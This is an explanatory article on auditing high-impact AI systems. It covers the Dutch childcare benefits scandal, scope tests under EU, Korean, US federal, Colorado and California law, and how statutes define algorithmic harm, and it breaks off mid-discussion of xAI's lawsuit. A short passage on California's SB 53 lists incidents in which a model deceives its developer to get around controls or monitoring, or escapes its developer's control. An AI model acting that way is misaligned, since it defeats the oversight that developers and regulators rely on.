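# Auditing high-impact AI systems: transparency, auditability and the legal definition of algorithmic harm

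## What an AI audit is and why regulators want one

An AI audit, or algorithmic audit, is a structured check of an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, against a stated criterion, with reported findings. The criterion may be a law against discrimination, a technical standard or the owner's claims about the system. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces, predicts reoffending or flags benefit claims for fraud. Legislators in Europe and the United States increasingly want such checks for high-impact systems, those the law singles out for their effect on people's rights, safety or access to essentials such as work, credit and housing. EU law calls these systems "high-risk".

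AI auditing draws on practices older than AI, including financial auditing and field experiments on discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes such an experiment, in which two testers who match in everything except one trait, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the researcher records any difference in how the landlord treats them.

### Audits and what people confuse them with

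The term "AI audit" has no settled meaning. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) points out that a legal requirement for an audit may be for a self-assessment or for a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. Several related terms add to the confusion.

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, how it works, what data it draws on, or why it reached a decision. For example, the EU's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk systems in an EU database. An explanation describes how a system arrived at an output in terms a person can follow, as when a bank writes to an applicant that her short credit history counted against her. Usually the system's owner writes the explanation, and the recipient has no way to check it.

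An impact assessment is a forecast of what might go wrong with a system and for whom. The system's owner normally writes it before putting the system to use, and EU data protection law requires one for risky uses of personal data. A conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the AI Act's version, in which the provider of a high-risk system signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For some systems, such as certain biometric ones, a "notified body" designated by a member state examines the technical documentation first.

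In an audit, someone gathers evidence about a system and compares that evidence with a criterion. In 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported racial bias in its scores. A system is auditable if it and its records make such a check possible. An auditor with access to logs, data and documentation can evaluate a system that is neither open to the public nor easy to explain, which is why Verma and colleagues treat auditability as separate from transparency.

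Audits also differ by who performs them. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, sets out the usual classification in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023). In a first-party audit, a company's own team reviews its tools. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, such as Deloitte or PwC, to do it. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation under review. Examples include ProPublica and the researchers behind Gender Shades, a 2018 MIT project that compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis software across sex and skin type. Outside auditors can publish what they like but often see only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas internal teams have access to nearly everything and publish little of it.

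### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An affair in the Netherlands illustrates much of the case for audits. Parents there who pay for formal childcare can claim an allowance from the state. The benefits office of the Tax and Customs Administration paid the allowance in advance and checked entitlement later, which in the early years sometimes meant five years later. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits through fake addresses, and politicians demanded a harder line. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the office received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would earn the sum back every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits.

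In the same year the office began to use a risk-classification model. The best account of it is the Dutch data protection authority's investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then compared each new application with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Employees told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications in a month went to a colleague for manual review; the office itself described a threshold of 0.8, with the next-highest-scoring applications added when too few reached it. A review could delay payment and usually led to a request for documents. The reviewer could not see which indicators had produced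 the score. The regulator still held that the EU's restriction on fully automated decisions did not apply, because a person carried out the review.

The model used a yes-or-no indicator of whether a claimant was a Dutch citizen. Being foreign raised the score, though according to the office's director it was never enough by itself to produce a high one. The office had some reason to consider nationality, since foreigners can claim the allowance only if they live in the country lawfully. But the indicator did not separate EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality, or other foreigners with a valid permit, from people who had no entitlement. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status would have predicted entitlement better and intruded less. The office never used one, so the regulator found its reliance on citizenship alone unnecessary and therefore unlawful.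 The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because citizenship no longer helped to predict errors when it retrained the model, not because anyone had objected.

The model did not use dual nationality, although many accounts put it at the centre of the affair. It counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also held another nationality. But the office had kept records of second nationalities that it should have removed in 2014. Over 1.4 million people had such an entry in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Staff used such nationality data to look for organised fraud. They requested counts of applicants by nationality and listed the nationalities of parents linked to a suspect childcare provider. They also retrieved data on every recent Bulgarian applicant in one case and every recent Ghanaian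 applicant in another, though their own notes on the Ghanaian case recorded no link between nationality and misuse.

A special team's search for childcare agencies that organised fraud seems to have done the worst damage, rather than the model. The office stopped the allowances of a suspect agency's customers as a group, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated them individually. The tax authority says the model did not select these cases, though the team sometimes looked up the parents' scores.

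Parents had almost no way to contest these decisions. They lost the allowance without learning why (NL Times, 2020). Until October 2019, the administrative courts upheld an "all or nothing" reading of the law, under which a small administrative error or an unpaid contribution could reduce a whole year's entitlement to zero, and the parent then had to repay everything. If the office suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal payment plan; the debt fell due in 24 equal instalments, and officials could seize cars and force the sale of homes. The statute had no hardship clause because the cabinet had argued that the office must operate like a machine. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) adds that officials told parents who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

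The number of families harmed is still disputed. The first documented case, which the National Ombudsman described in 2017, involved 232 families. The tax office later admitted to singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny as dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Compensation figures may overstate the number of victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported a finding by the newspaper NRC, based on the accounts of seven insiders, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Accounts also differ on how many children the authorities took from their homes. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) puts the number in the hundreds, while Busuioc and colleagues put it in the thousands.

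The data protection authority found three practices unlawful: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, scoring people on citizenship, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It held that the last two also discriminated by nationality, but it could not establish discrimination by race. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The parliamentary inquiry examined the anti-fraud policy and left risk profiles to the regulator. In December 2020 it concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government fell soon afterwards. Litigation continues, and in December 2026 three members of parliament questioned the government about a new judgment that holds the State liable for harm to an affected parent's children (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti,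 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### What regulators hope to gain

The data protection authority made progress in its investigation because it could demand evidence, and the difficulties it faced explain most of what lawmakers now want from auditability. The investigation began with two tip-offs in 2017. In a letter answering its questions, the tax authority said it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to pick people for extra checks. Almost two years passed before the director of the benefits office conceded that this was incorrect or incomplete. Kun describes accountability as a relationship in which a forum can obtain information from a party, discuss it, and impose a sanction. Obtaining the information is the weakest step, because the forum often depends on the party's cooperation for the details. It is even harder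 with a private company, which can claim trade secrecy.

The regulator could not settle from the letters whether the model used citizenship or second nationality, but it could from eight scorecards, tables that listed each indicator with its weight. Citizenship was in the model, which contradicted one of the tax authority's claims, and second nationality was not, which confirmed another. The regulator could not check other claims because records were missing. The office had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so nobody could verify its statement that the citizenship indicator dated from 2013. An employee had deleted the nationality queries, citing data protection rules, and only one result was found, in a staff member's own files. To test an owner's claims, a regulator therefore needs the law to require the records well before any suspicion arises.

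The system was also opaque to the office's own staff, who reviewed files without knowing why the model had picked them. The German Marshall Fund observes that opacity does not make a system discriminate, but it hides the fault and makes decisions harder to challenge. The burden of proof then falls on the affected person. Dutch parents had to document their own entitlement, and a parent who suspected discrimination would have had to prove that too, using a single file. That file could show that the office had checked the family, but showing that it checked foreigners more often would require the scorecard or everyone's files.

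A duty to publish would have helped with some of this, since a public list of indicators that included "Dutch citizen" would probably have drawn questions years earlier. But the 2017 letter was also a kind of disclosure, and it was wrong. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure in the strict sense, where outsiders see the documents or data themselves, from explanation, where the owner decides what to describe and nobody checks the description. They fear that lawmakers are accepting explanation in place of disclosure.

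Most readers cannot tell from computer code or a list of a model's features how the model turns what it has learned into predictions, still less whether it treats groups differently in practice. Somebody has to compare the model's results across groups, and somebody has to be able to act on the findings. Busuioc and colleagues call disclosure necessary but insufficient, and where it has no effect they blame weak institutions for failing to take up the information. An audit fills part of that gap because it assigns the checking to a particular person. It can also cover material that a company would never publish.

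### Two objections

A bad audit can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance and so cover for harmful or illegal practices. One of its examples concerns the US Federal Trade Commission, which often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

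Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' final report, published in July 2020, was scathing, especially about the company's handling of election misinformation. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change the auditors called for, and nothing obliged it to make any.

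The German Marshall Fund recommends tightening audits rather than abandoning them. It says the rules should settle beforehand who audits and with what access, which parts of the system and its surroundings they examine, for what purpose, and by what method and standard. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software was an early attempt to put some of this into statute. The recommendation is reasonable, but it implies that audit requirements may result in undeserved credit until those points are settled. The Facebook case also suggests that even a good auditor achieves little unless the law attaches consequences to the findings.

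The AI Now Institute goes further and doubts that audits should be central to policy. It argues that audits require a company to inspect and document its systems but forbid nothing, so a large firm can absorb them as a cost of doing business. Since there is no agreed standard of harm, whoever conducts the audit can limit it to the least threatening questions. The job of finding harm falls to researchers and affected communities with few resources, while the companies control their access to data. AI Now also argues that audits draw attention away from business models, market power and outright prohibitions. It notes that the US Chamber of Commerce backed voluntary frameworks while calling prescriptive regulation premature. This is good evidence of what industry prefers, but weaker evidence that legislatures would have passed stricter rules if audits had not been an option.

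The Dutch affair gives this objection some support. An audit of the risk model alone would have caught the citizenship indicator and left the all-or-nothing rule in place. That rule ended with a court ruling. But AI Now mainly objects to audits as a substitute for regulation. It credits third-party audits with spurring public campaigns, and it contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections by regulators who have a clear legal standard to apply, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. The Dutch data protection authority's investigation was such an inspection, and missing records still hampered it. An outright ban on scoring people by citizenship would have faced the same problem, because someone would still have had to find out that the indicator was in the model.

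## Deciding whether a system is high-impact

A legal duty to test, document or explain an AI system applies only if the system falls within the law's scope. Scope usually depends on which area of life a decision belongs to and how much the software contributes to that decision. Lawmakers need both criteria, because a law that covered every tool an employer uses in hiring would include the spell-checker used for rejection letters, and a law that covered every automated decision would include spam filters.

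The domain, or area of life, is the easier question, though some legislators have put it off. Canada's lapsed bill, for example, left the criteria for "high-impact" to later regulations. Most lists include work, education, credit and health care in some form, but their exact coverage differs. The EU's list includes software that targets job advertisements, while the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves out advertising altogether. Colorado covers only jobs that create an employer-employee relationship, whereas California also covers work for independent contractors. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado covers insurance and public benefits, which California does not.

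Whether a system counts as high-impact can depend as much on a law's exclusions as on its list of covered uses. The Dutch childcare model scored claims for a public benefit, so it would clearly fall within the EU's list. Colorado's statute also covers public benefits but exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. An agency with a similar model could argue that the statute does not apply, at least if it described the model as a fraud control.

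### Five scope tests

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

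A system on the list can still escape through Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit one of four cases:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
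- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs to a common layout would probably be exempt. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, for example to predict their performance at work. The supplier decides whether its system is exempt, but must document its reasoning before sale and show it to the authorities on request.

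The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, it set the date at 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

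South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines. It defines "high-impact AI" as a system that operates in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. One listed area is judgments or evaluations that significantly affect individual rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening. The definition sets no minimum for how much the software must contribute to a decision. A business must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, so they are more likely to cover a software vendor than an employer that merely uses the product.

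**US federal agencies.** In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds only federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The interests it lists include access to employment. A use can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place, such as testing before use and an impact assessment.

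Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces a 2024 law that never came into operation, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It concerns "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which covers nearly any software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person. The phrase "materially influence" is what mainly limits the act's scope. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Clerical and trivial uses do not meet this test.

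**California.** The state's privacy regulations use the same term, ADMT, for a much smaller class of software, and their duties also begin on 1 January 2027. The technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises the rules, a person counts as involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The rules bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy act. A company qualifies if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, has data on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such thresholds and also covers nonprofits.

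### A résumé-ranking tool under each test

Suppose 87 people apply for a job. Software scores and ranks them, and a recruiter reads the ranked list before choosing ten to interview. The numbers come from an example in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

| Test | Does it cover the tool? | The fact that decides |
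|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | The tool evaluates individual applicants, which is profiling |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably | Whether the ranking may significantly affect applicants' rights |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Only at a federal agency | Whether the list is a principal basis for choosing interviewees |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, unless the employer proves otherwise | What the recruiter relied on besides the list |
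| California's ADMT rules | It depends on the recruiter | Whether the recruiter analyses other information about each applicant |

In the EU, the tool is high-risk however the recruiter uses it, because it profiles applicants for a listed purpose. Reading all 87 résumés herself would not change that. In California, the classification depends on how she uses the tool. If she reads every résumé, understands what the ranking measures and can pick any applicant, the tool is not ADMT and the rules do not apply.

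A more realistic recruiter opens only the first fifteen files. She has analysed those applicants, but she has seen only a rank for the person in sixtieth place. On a natural reading of California's test, the software has substantially replaced human judgment about that person, even if it has not done so for the top fifteen. An auditor should therefore ask what the recruiter did with the applicants she turned down, because an employer's account of careful human review will usually be about the shortlist.

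The answer also changes if the tool produces text instead of ranks. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that lists each applicant's past jobs in the same order would seem to be excluded. But the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied the August draft, proposed to count "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. A summary that called someone "overqualified" could therefore cost the tool its exclusion. Many language-model summaries contain at least one such phrase, so an auditor would have to read a sample of the tool's summaries to check for them.

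An employer might also paste the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten. The employer gets little legal protection from the fact that the chatbot was not built for hiring. Under the AI Act, anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the duties of its provider. Colorado's exemption for general chatbots that talk to consumers applies only if nobody intends to use them in a consequential decision, and this employer does. The chatbot's maker must provide documentation in Colorado only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for such decisions.

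### Human review as a way out

The AI Act and M-25-21 require human oversight of the systems they cover, whereas in California human oversight takes a system out of coverage. In Colorado, human involvement can also keep a system out of coverage, because an employer can point to its recruiter's own work to show that the software had no material influence. If a covered tool helped to reject an applicant, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision.

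California's approach gives a firm a reason to add a nominal human reviewer. Suppose the software requires the recruiter to click "confirm" under each shortlist. The click fails California's test because she has analysed nothing except the list. But the firm is the first to apply the test, and if it wrongly concludes that she is involved enough, it will not notify applicants about the tool. Applicants who do not know about the tool have no reason to complain about it. The AI Act's exemption also relies on self-assessment, but that assessment at least produces a document.

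In the childcare affair, the Dutch regulator accepted that manual review was enough to avoid the EU's restriction on fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under California's wording, the Dutch review would be borderline. The officials examined documents and could presumably decide for the claimant, but they probably could not have known how to interpret a number that came without reasons.

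Under the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The organisation using the system must choose people with the competence, training and authority for the task. M-25-21 and the Korean act also require human oversight, but in more general terms.

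Colorado's statute defines the "meaningful human review" that a rejected applicant can request. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They must also know the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of input used and the main factors behind the output. The deployer (the organisation that uses the software to decide about people) has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

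The August draft tried to make the definition harder to satisfy in name only. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Senior management could not influence the result, and the deployer had to keep timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification. The reviewer also could not use ADMT in the review. The adopted rules kept this ban, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter.

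It is difficult to prove that a reviewer does not simply default to the output. If a recruiter agrees with the ranking 98% of the time, she may be rubber-stamping it, or the ranking may be good, so the agreement rate alone is not enough. A judgment she recorded before seeing the score would be better evidence. If there is none, access logs can show whether she opened an applicant's file and for how long. This is often enough to rule out a serious review, but it cannot prove that one took place.

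### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Colorado's statute does not say how small a factor must be to count as de minimis, and it lets the attorney general clarify the point. In its August notice the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, offered two definitions for comment:

- Under Standard 1, an output was de minimis only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. It made no difference that other factors had mattered more.
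- Under Standard 2, an output was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", and an employer could argue this by showing that independent evidence had played a significantly larger role.

If a recruiter reads all 87 résumés closely and uses the ranking only to settle a few near-ties, the law would probably cover her employer under Standard 1 but not under Standard 2.

Under both versions, the department would presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had seen it or it had filtered what she saw, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer could rebut this presumption with evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips thought the description fitted most résumé-ranking software, and noted in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger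 the presumption.

Business groups wanted a narrower law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had already complained in July that Colorado's threshold was far below California's. CCIA (2026) warned that the broad wording could discourage innovation and disrupt routine business, and asked for rules that tightened it. Standard 2 partly met this request. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged that, given how companies work today, the standard would make it easier to claim that a tool falls outside the act.

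The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice but criticized the presumption. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the Chamber, argues that the "consistent with the outcome" condition confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool still triggers the presumption. The logic seems right, but the objection is weaker against a presumption, since the reviewer in this example should have evidence to rebut it. An applicant has no access to that evidence, so if the burden fell on her, most nominal reviews would pass.

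Consumer groups thought the draft too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) commented with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its counsel testified at the hearing on 26 October. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Standard 2 gives some grounds for that worry. Much of the evidence that rebuts the presumption, such as a reviewer's authority and expertise, comes from the employer's own files, and a company can write a job description that grants authority the reviewer never uses. The requirement to show that the reviewer analysed substantial other information is the stronger safeguard, since that analysis should leave a record for each applicant.

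The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. Staney describes a presumption that applies when a tool produces a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. His account does not mention a condition that the output be consistent with the outcome, and it lists a decision that went against the output as evidence for the employer. If that condition was removed, the Chamber's victory is odd, because the presumption is now wider and an employer who disagreed with the software would have to prove it.

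The adopted rules contain a hiring example close to the one above, in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each AI score. The rules presume that the score mattered because the manager saw it, but the employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. That evidence can cover the manager's independent analysis, authority and expertise, and whether the manager had reasonable time for the review. If the manager hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

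Business groups also objected to the timetable. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication and the first duties, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar complaints from technology and banking groups. The department kept the date of 1 January 2027 but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The courts may give employers more time. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the predecessor law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

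In early December the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, who until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must give applicants notices, explanations and a chance of human review. Colorado now leaves it to other laws to determine whether the employer's ranking discriminated against anyone.

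## What current laws count as harm

Once a law covers a system, an auditor needs to know which of the system's effects the law counts as harm. Suppose one of the 87 job applicants from the earlier example has a gap in her employment history because she spent two years raising a child. The software marks applicants down for such gaps and ranks her sixtieth, and the recruiter never opens her file. She is not physically injured, but she has lost the chance of an interview and perhaps a salary, and women probably lose more interviews than men because of the same criterion. Whether any of this is legally harm depends on the statute.

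### Injury and loss

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act contained one of the few general definitions of harm. The government introduced it in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Section 5 defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual, which left out damage to a community or the environment. The definition set no minimum severity and did not require a diagnosis for psychological harm. The bill also exempted federal government institutions, so it would not have applied to a federal benefits agency using a model like the Dutch one.

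Discrimination had its own term, "biased output". This meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Outputs meant to reduce a group's disadvantage did not count. The applicant's case could fit, since sex and family status are both prohibited grounds, and nobody would have to put a dollar value on a lost interview. But although a company had to assess and reduce the risk of both harm and biased output, it had to notify the minister only of "material harm", so a biased ranking that caused no provable loss could have gone unreported.

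The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines damage in order to settle who can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product, a category that now expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 6 recognises only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
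- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

A claimant who has suffered one of these harms can also recover the financial losses that follow from it. Someone injured by a faulty robot can therefore claim lost wages, but the rejected applicant cannot, because her lost wages did not result from an injury. According to the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with other kinds of claim, including some about discrimination, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

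For auditors, the directive's rules on evidence may matter more than the kinds of damage it covers. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. These rules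 put a company with poor records in a weaker position than one with good records, the reverse of what happened in the Dutch affair.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, concerns harm on a much larger scale. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

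- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

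The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

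Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. Under the first clause, the theft of a model's weights is not an incident until it leads to an injury. The law does not cover the applicant's case, even if a frontier model ranked her.

### Harm to rights under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it can recognise harm to the applicant even without an injury or financial loss. The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, including privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. The act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it never defines harm. Recital 5 only lists forms it may take, which are material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic. A company that assesses a hiring tool's "risk to fundamental rights" must therefore decide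 for itself how severe a lost interview is.

After something has gone wrong, the act uses the narrower term "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The clause on rights does not repeat the word "serious", so read literally, it could cover one unlawful rejection.

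Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The provider must first establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A death is easy to recognise, but deciding whether a tool has discriminated takes a legal judgement, because EU equality law lets an employer justify some indirect disadvantages. Providers have to make that judgement about tools they built themselves, so they will probably under-report discrimination.

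Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to show that anyone broke the law.

### Colorado's 2024 act

IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* notes that Colorado's act covered only one algorithmic harm, discrimination in consequential decisions. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, religion, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English.

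"Treatment" would cover a tool that scored women lower because they were women. "Impact" would cover one that penalised career gaps, if the effect fell mainly on women and the law forbade it. The act had no numerical test of its own, so an auditor could measure the gap between men and women but would have to look to other discrimination law to determine whether the gap was unlawful. The definition also excluded systems that a company used only to test itself for discrimination, or only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

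Developers and deployers owed consumers "reasonable care" to protect them from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and, every year, complete an impact assessment and review whether its system was discriminating. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Developers had a similar duty to report risks to the attorney general and their customers. The act excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the programme and the assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce it. A company that had done the required work could rely on a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

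Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 "with reservations", although industry groups such as the Consumer Technology Association had urged him to reject it (Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024)). His main legal objection, reported in DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails*, was that the act departed from the usual practice of prohibiting discriminatory conduct and regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent". This is only partly right, because US employment law has covered unintended effects since 1971, and a careful company whose tool turned out to discriminate would not necessarily have broken the act's duty of care. But the act did require companies to search for such effects before anyone complained, which was new for most of them.

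Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, asked for a veto on other grounds. It argued that a law about AI alone ignores offline discrimination, and that people can't always tell whether a biased result came from the training data, the person who approved the decision or something else. It wanted stronger civil rights law covering both AI and offline discrimination. Consistency is a reasonable aim, but ordinary civil rights law depends heavily on victims noticing a pattern, which is hard for a rejected applicant who sees only her own result.

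The act's supporters in government also wavered. Weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and other officials asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027, and in August Weiser called it "really problematic". In a special session that month, the legislature only moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

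### xAI's lawsuit

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court on 9 April, quotes these statements as evidence that the state's own leaders thought the act flawed. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, argued that the act covered Grok because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting, and that each violation could cost $20,000. It made four constitutional claims.

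xAI claimed that the duty to avoid discrimination would violate its free-speech rights by forcing it to change Grok's answers to match the state's views on race and other subjects. A clause in the act ruled out any obligation that adversely affected First Amendment rights, but it only partly answers the complaint because it is so general that a developer would have little idea which obligations it could ignore.

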